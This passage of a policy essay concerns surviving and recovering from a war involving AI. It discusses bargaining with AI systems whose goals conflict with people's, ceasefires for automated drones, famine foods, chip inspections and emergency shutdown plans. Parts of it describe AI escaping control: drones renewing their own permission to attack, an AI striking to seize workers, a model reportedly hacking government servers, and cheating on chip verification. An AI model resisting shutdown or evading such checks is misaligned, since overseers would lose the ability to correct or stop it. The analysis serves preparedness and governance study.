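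Survivors would also have to work out what they were fighting. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which players acted as senior American officials during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The players found that the country's response to other states depended heavily on identifying the attacker correctly. Identifying the attacker would be even harder after a war between states with AI forces. A drone attack on a power station might come from a machine that no longer obeyed anyone, or from an enemy general who was still fighting.

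### Whether people and AI systems could make peace

If people can't defeat an AI, they might reach a settlement with it. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies Fearon's bargaining theory of war to AI systems whose goals conflict with ours and whose power roughly equals ours. As with rival states, both sides would normally do better with a deal than a war.

But the two sides may disagree about the odds. Suppose that war would destroy a fifth of the value of what they are fighting over. If each side thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, each expects war to yield 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of the original value, and no division can give both that much. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely between people and AI. They have no earlier wars with each other to learn from, test scores are a poor measure of fighting ability, and many people may refuse to believe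 that a machine could be a serious opponent.

The commitment problem that troubles rival states would also be worse between people and AI systems. AI systems tend to improve, sometimes suddenly, so people would have little reason to trust an agreement that the AI could soon be powerful enough to break. Some of the things people would most want to negotiate are also sources of power. An off-switch would give people power over the AI, and letting it improve itself may soon give it power over them. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because even a limited right to improve would shift power towards the AI.

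He also doubts that the two sides could keep a war limited. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that enemies often restrain themselves without a formal agreement by stopping at lines both can recognise, such as a coast or the use of nuclear weapons. Many of these lines work because each side has something similar to lose. But AI systems may have no civilians to protect and no territory of their own, and their data centres may be inside human cities, where people can't attack them without killing other people.

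Goldstein illustrates the problem with a simple game. Each side gets 0.4 if both keep the war limited and 0.1 if both fight without limits. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Holding back is worthwhile only for a side that thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. People who had just lived through a world war might find it hard to be that confident that an AI system would hold back.

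His suggested remedies include better measurement of what AI systems can do, limits on how fast they improve, and trade that gives both sides more to lose. He also suggests giving AI systems a territory, such as Antarctica, so that a conflict could focus on its borders. Those borders might supply the missing line, but the territory could also help the AI systems become self-sufficient, which would worsen the shift in power.

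Mutual dependence is the best reason to expect peace. An AI that needs human workers would seriously harm itself by going to war with them, which leaves more room for a deal. A war could also destroy the chips and power stations it runs on. Rendall and colleagues mention the possibility that advanced AI could help countries make binding commitments. If that also worked between people and AI, it would answer part of Goldstein's argument. But people would have to check the commitments of a system that understood the checks better than they did.

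Goldstein's account of shifting power assumes that the AI is getting stronger. After a war, an AI that depended on people might be getting weaker as its chips wore out, and it would then be the side with a reason to strike early, perhaps to seize workers or a surviving factory. People would be wise to offer such a system an acceptable way to keep existing. If the AI were self-sufficient and growing, it would know that people were the ones with a reason to attack at once.

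None of this applies to an AI far more powerful than people. Goldstein compares that case to a person stepping on an anthill, where neither side bargains because the stronger one has almost nothing to lose.

Even a lasting peace might not give people back control. Survivors could probably accept terms that left them land, food and some industry. To pass the control test, they would also need a real say over what the AI did and a way to correct it. The AI would have most reason to refuse these concessions, and survivors would have the best chance of winning them while it still needed their labour.

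## What recovery would require and what can be prepared beforehand

People who have just survived a war will be hungry and short of time, so they will mostly have to make do with what somebody prepared earlier. They first need the fighting to stop. Then they need food, power and water until normal harvests return, and later a way to keep the AI contest from starting again. Governments could prepare for all of this beforehand, at very different costs:

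| Measure | Test of recovery it serves | Cost | Whether anyone has done it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons whose permission to attack expires | Population, control | Some loss of military effectiveness | For some mines, but not as a rule for drones |
| A hotline linking all nuclear states | Population | Probably small next to any weapons programme | Only between pairs or small groups of states |
| Foods that need little sunlight | Population | Cheap to plan, expensive to build | Companies make several, but nobody has tried an emergency expansion |
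| Island refuges | Population, industry | Reserves of fuel, spare parts and seed | Some islands are well placed, but none is fully equipped |
| Stored seeds and knowledge | Population, industry | About $9 million to build the Svalbard seed vault | Yes |
| Manual control of power and water | Industry, control | Extra staff, training and switches | Yes, in places |
| Inspection of AI chips and data centres | Control | Unknown; nuclear inspections cost roughly €150 million a year | Not under any treaty |

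### Ending a war between automated forces

To end a war, somebody with authority has to order the forces to stop fighting, the order has to reach them, and they have to accept it as genuine. In August 1945 Emperor Hirohito announced Japan's surrender on the radio, and members of his family flew to overseas headquarters to make sure the armies obeyed. Hiroo Onoda, a lieutenant in the Philippines, fought on until 1974, when his former commander went there and relieved him of duty.

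A strike on a capital could kill everyone with the authority to surrender. From the early 1960s, American nuclear plans included an option to spare the Soviet leadership at first, partly so that somebody would be left to negotiate. But those leaders would also order any retaliation, which gave an attacker a reason to kill them. Lines of succession help, but a surviving minister would still have to prove her identity to her own forces and to an enemy who knew that AI could fake her voice. Rival governments could exchange authentication codes before a war.

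They would also need a working link. *The CATALINK Brief* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), points out that existing hotlines mostly connect two governments, while an escalating war could involve more. IST, a Californian think tank, is developing a last-resort network for all nuclear states. A simple device called the Puck would send text messages within minutes over a permanent web of relays on several frequencies. The design is open source, so rivals could check it for hidden flaws. The Nautilus Institute's *Last Chance* (2020), an early description of the network, presents it as an addition to existing hotlines. Switzerland and Germany have promised IST support through 2027, but IST still describes what the system would do "if implemented".

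A hotline would let leaders agree on a ceasefire, but each would still have to get the order to their own drones. Designers decide long before a war what a weapon will do when it loses contact. They can make it return home, which lets an enemy defeat it by jamming its radio, or make it carry on, in which case nobody can call it back.

Naval mines can remain dangerous after whoever laid them loses control of them. A 1907 Hague convention requires unanchored contact mines to become harmless within an hour of that loss of control. A 1996 protocol requires anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy or disable themselves, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. The Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged Iranian centrifuges, was programmed to stop spreading after a set date.

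Drones could follow the same principle if their permission to attack lapsed after, say, two days unless a commander renewed it. An enemy would have to jam them for two days to stop them, while a ceasefire would take hold within two days even if every communication link had failed. At the failure rate that the mine rule allows, about 100 drones in an army of 100,000 would keep attacking. The time limit also wouldn't stop an AI system that had escaped control and could renew its own permission.

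If one of those 100 drones hits a power station after the ceasefire, the victims can't easily tell whether it malfunctioned or the other side deliberately broke the agreement. The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026) discusses an OpenAI model that hacked into Australian government servers, which raised the prospect of hostile acts that no government had decided on. A ceasefire could prepare for such acts by having each side declare which machines it had lost contact with and help the other shoot them down.

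Al Majalla's *Artificial intelligence is rewriting the rules of war and peace* argues that ceasefire agreements and border monitoring are no longer enough when algorithms classify targets and recommend strikes. A drone on standby looks the same as one that is switched off, and new software can change its orders in seconds. Inspectors could more easily check physical steps, such as each side removing its drones' batteries and warheads and locking them in separate stores, which would take days to reverse. No equivalent check exists for cyberweapons, because nobody can prove that they have deleted every copy of a program.

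Fred Iklé complained in *Every War Must End* (1971) that governments plan in detail how to start a war but give little thought to how it will end. In Fearon's terms, fighting can settle a disagreement about who is stronger, but it doesn't make anyone's promises easier to believe. The political scientist Virginia Page Fortna found in *Peace Time* (2004) that ceasefires between states lasted longer if they included measures such as demilitarised zones, outside guarantees and joint commissions to settle disputes. A joint commission would be especially useful where machines cause incidents that their owners didn't order. But outside guarantees need a strong country or institution to provide them, and a world war might leave none.

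### Food, power and water in the first years

After a severe nuclear winter, crops could fail for years, and stored food would probably run out long before they recovered. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) studies foods that people could produce with little sunlight. Its researchers estimate that seaweed farms could supply the equivalent of 45 per cent of human food demand within 9 to 14 months, including seaweed used for animal feed and fuel. Bacteria that feed on natural gas could meet perhaps a tenth of the world's protein needs by the end of the first year. Converted paper mills could start making sugar from wood and straw after about five months, at a retail price of roughly 80 cents a kilogram. At that price, a day's calories would cost less than 50 cents, although people could not live on sugar alone.

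These estimates assume construction around the clock, with enough steel, rope, gas and ships. They apply if smoke has ruined the harvests but many countries still have working industry. A region without electricity couldn't build a protein plant, but it could still plant hardy crops such as potatoes in warmer places, slaughter most of its livestock so that people could eat the feed grain, and ration what was left. A 2024 study led by ALLFED's Morgan Rivers concluded that adaptation and continued trade could greatly reduce famine in a nuclear winter. It is doubtful that trade would continue, since the war might have sunk the ships and turned trading partners into enemies.

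In 2016 Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce estimated that planning, research and development for such foods would cost at most $400 for each life saved. The figure depends on guesses about how often harvests will fail badly and whether governments would use the plans. But even if the true cost were a hundred times higher, $40,000 would be far less than rich countries will pay to save a life through road safety measures.

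Some places would need less help. The New Zealand researchers Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson compared 38 island nations as refuges from nuclear winter, using 13 factors that included food, energy and manufacturing. Australia did best overall, followed closely by New Zealand, and Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu also looked promising. Such a refuge could pass all three tests at home because its government would still be working, but Australia's military ties to the United States could make it a target. New Zealand closed its only oil refinery in 2022, so its farms depend on imported diesel. It grows far more food than its people need but would struggle to harvest and move it without fuel. It could prepare by storing diesel, or by growing oilseed crops and building plants to turn them into fuel.

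Refuges are also less use against hostile AI than against famine, because drones and computer networks can cross oceans.

Reserves on the mainland help too. Finland keeps at least six months' worth of grain. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault, in the Norwegian Arctic, has already helped people recover from a war. An agricultural research centre that had lost access to its seed bank near Aleppo during the Syrian civil war began withdrawing its seeds from the vault in 2015, grew them in Lebanon and Morocco, and later returned fresh copies. This effort required aircraft and two countries at peace, so survivors of a global war would be better off with several smaller seed banks close to farmland. Practical knowledge should also be stored locally, since a paper manual beside the local water pump may be more useful in the first year than an encyclopaedia in an Arctic mine.

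Recovery also requires people who can run essential equipment, such as pumps, without a computer. In December 2015 hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by taking over the software that controlled dozens of substations. Staff drove to the substations, closed the switches by hand and restored power within hours. If the grid had been more automated and had fewer staff, the outage might have lasted much longer.

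Restarting a grid after a total blackout is hard because most power stations need outside electricity to start. In 2018 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had engineers practise this on Plum Island, near New York, during a simulated cyberattack.

Manual operation helps meet the control test as well as the industry test, because it lets survivors do without an AI system they want to switch off.

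### Keeping the contest from starting again

After a war, the surviving states could continue racing towards superintelligence, or resume the race once they had rebuilt. Most proposals to prevent this would limit computing power, because training an advanced model takes many specialised chips that only a few factories can make. Inspectors would count chips as they leave the factory, use satellites to look for large data centres, and check what the declared ones are used for.

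In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit described how the last of these checks could work. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training, and the developer would keep a record of the training run. Inspectors would take a random sample of chips, read the snapshots and rerun small parts of the training to see whether the record was true. If a country declared a million chips and secretly used 10,000 of them for a banned run, inspectors who checked 300 at random would have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one from the run. If the run used only 1,000 chips and took ten times as long, one such inspection would have a 26 per cent chance of finding it, but ten inspections would raise the chance to 95 per cent.

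Sampling cannot detect undeclared chips. Satellites can find a gigawatt data centre, but a small one is much easier to hide. A thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 design, could perform 10²⁴ operations in about a month while using about 1.4 megawatts, as much as a large office building. That number of operations is roughly a twentieth of what the research group Epoch AI estimates went into GPT-4. Any limit on computing would have to fall as algorithms improved. Inspectors would also struggle to find a finished model, because it fits on a few hard drives.

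Mauricio Baker and colleagues at RAND and elsewhere concluded in 2025 that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI through six largely independent methods, from security features inside chips to protection for whistleblowers. But much of the technology either doesn't exist yet or hasn't been tested against a determined cheat. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built optional software that can estimate a chip's location. This is useful for catching smugglers, but it can't show what a chip is computing.

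A war would make some of this easier, since fewer chip plants would be left to watch. But without a register of existing chips, a government could hide thousands of them and claim the war had destroyed them. An international register, with copies in several countries, would therefore be worth starting now even if no limits on AI followed for years.

### The US–China incident channel

In September 2026, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that their texts are nearly identical, except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI". ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications,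 which may matter more once a war is close.

In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the United States and China should be able to warn each other promptly about serious incidents. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him as also hoping to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The next session of the dialogue was due that month. But on 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that no public statement identified who would staff the warning channel or what would follow an alert. Neither government appears to have announced since then that the session took place.

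Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go further than the earlier pledges on nuclear weapons. However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement appears in no written statement from the talks. China's account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), says Xi called for AI to remain under human control but does not mention military operations. Washington has not explained what counts as involvement. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander must confirm every strike or only approve the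 operation as a whole.

The channel's larger weakness is that the governments may have little information to send through it. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no American federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. American officials might therefore learn of an incident from the press. The main federal testing centre has a budget of $15 million a year, against almost $90 million for its British counterpart, although American companies released 59 notable models in 2025 and British companies released one. China has stricter rules but no central body for AI safety. It splits oversight among several ministries and agencies, so a Chinese official might have to consult several of them before answering a query.

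Even a well-staffed hotline works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The two governments could make an answer more likely by agreeing beforehand on examples of when to use the hotline. For instance, they could decide whether Washington should have used it when a chatbot's false report nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or prolong a war, and that developing them should come first.

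The channel takes very little to maintain and could prevent a misunderstanding early in a crisis, so it is worth having even in its present state, though it doesn't limit what either country builds. The wider relationship is also unsteady. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, and on 30 November it warned its companies of growing risks in China. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Chine : Washington met en garde ses entreprises contre des risques « accrus »* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

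### Emergency plans for loss of control

Governments rehearse for floods, epidemics and nuclear accidents, and some have begun to prepare for AI emergencies too. China's national emergency plan of 2025 lists AI safety as a concern alongside epidemics and cyberattacks. Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The 15-day deadline is too slow for incidents involving AI agents that can copy themselves in minutes.

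The draft treaty *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would have countries develop and test emergency response plans together, as well as limit computing power and set up new communication channels. It leaves planners to decide who may cut the power to a data centre and what evidence that person needs, and to work out which hospitals and water systems would fail as a result. They would also need a way to tell other nuclear states that the shutdown was not a preparation for war.

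If a warning is ambiguous, a company may hesitate to shut down a system that earns billions. Governments could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance to compensate companies for false alarms and by testing the shutdown once a year. A test would also reveal whether anyone had come to depend on the system. These plans help most with the control test before an AI has spread widely, because the known emergency measures against one that already has are all unreliable.

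### A treaty against AI-enabled war

Governments could try to outlaw the war itself instead of limiting chips. Carayannis and Draper (2022), in *Optimising peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*, propose a treaty under which states promise not to start or fight wars with one another, above all with nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons, including those enhanced by AI. It would take effect once 40 countries had ratified it, and complaints of a breach would go to the United Nations. A separate convention would ban cyberweapons and any AGI or superintelligence built as a weapon.

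The two expect the treaty to work in two ways. A state that had promised peace would look less threatening, so its rivals would have less reason to attack its AI programme. A superintelligence might also treat the treaty as evidence of what humanity wants, and hesitate to fight a war even if its owner ordered one. They suggest that a young superintelligence could be invited to sign.

One objection is that rivals would sign the treaty and break it. In response, Carayannis and Draper cite Giovanni Mantilla's research on why Britain and the United States joined the 1949 Geneva Conventions. He found that officials cared about looking civilised as well as about their countries' interests, and sometimes accepted rules they disliked to avoid standing alone. A state that broke the peace treaty would likewise face the world's disapproval.

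This is a fair account of why states sign treaties, but a weak reason to expect a great power to give up a decisive advantage. Germany, Italy and Japan all signed the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, which renounced war, and later invaded other countries. The proposed AI convention is modelled on the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed that convention in 1972 and then expanded its secret biological weapons programme. A superintelligence that read the treaty would presumably read this history too, and nobody knows how to make one care about either.

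Forty ratifications might also leave out every country that matters. *Global, selective, or both?* argues that only global agreements can prevent an arms race in AI weapons, because one country that builds them gives the others a reason to follow. That seems too strict for superintelligence. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles through bilateral treaties, since no other country had nearly as many, and the same approach could cover most of today's advanced AI. A peace treaty might make such an agreement easier to defend at home, but it would do little without inspections.

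### Whether preparation makes war more likely

In 1981 T. K. Jones, a Pentagon official, told the journalist Robert Scheer that most Americans could survive a nuclear war if they dug holes and covered them with doors and earth. Many people found this alarming, because a government that believed it might take more risks. American analysts had worried about Soviet civil defence for the same reason. In the race model, too, teams that expect to recover from a disaster take fewer precautions against it.

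Preparation would do more harm than good if it made war sufficiently more likely. Suppose that a war would kill two billion people without preparations and one billion with them, and that the chance of war this century is 10 per cent. Preparation would then save lives on average unless it raised that chance above 20 per cent. It seems unlikely that seaweed farms and grain stores would double the risk of war, because a leader who expects to lose the capital, the army and probably his own life has plenty of reasons for caution even if the survivors would have food.

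The worry is more serious where fear of famine helps deter an attack. Smoke from an enemy's burning cities could starve the attacker's own people even if the enemy never fired back. Mikhail Gorbachev later said that research on nuclear winter had influenced him. If a large country could feed itself through a nuclear winter and its rivals could not, its leaders would have one less reason not to attack.

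Bunkers for leaders and missile defences are more dangerous than fuel stores in New Zealand, because they protect the people who decide on war or protect one side from retaliation. Food research is safest when everyone can use it, since it then gives no country an advantage. The seed vault in Svalbard already works this way, and holds seeds from the United States, Russia and North Korea.
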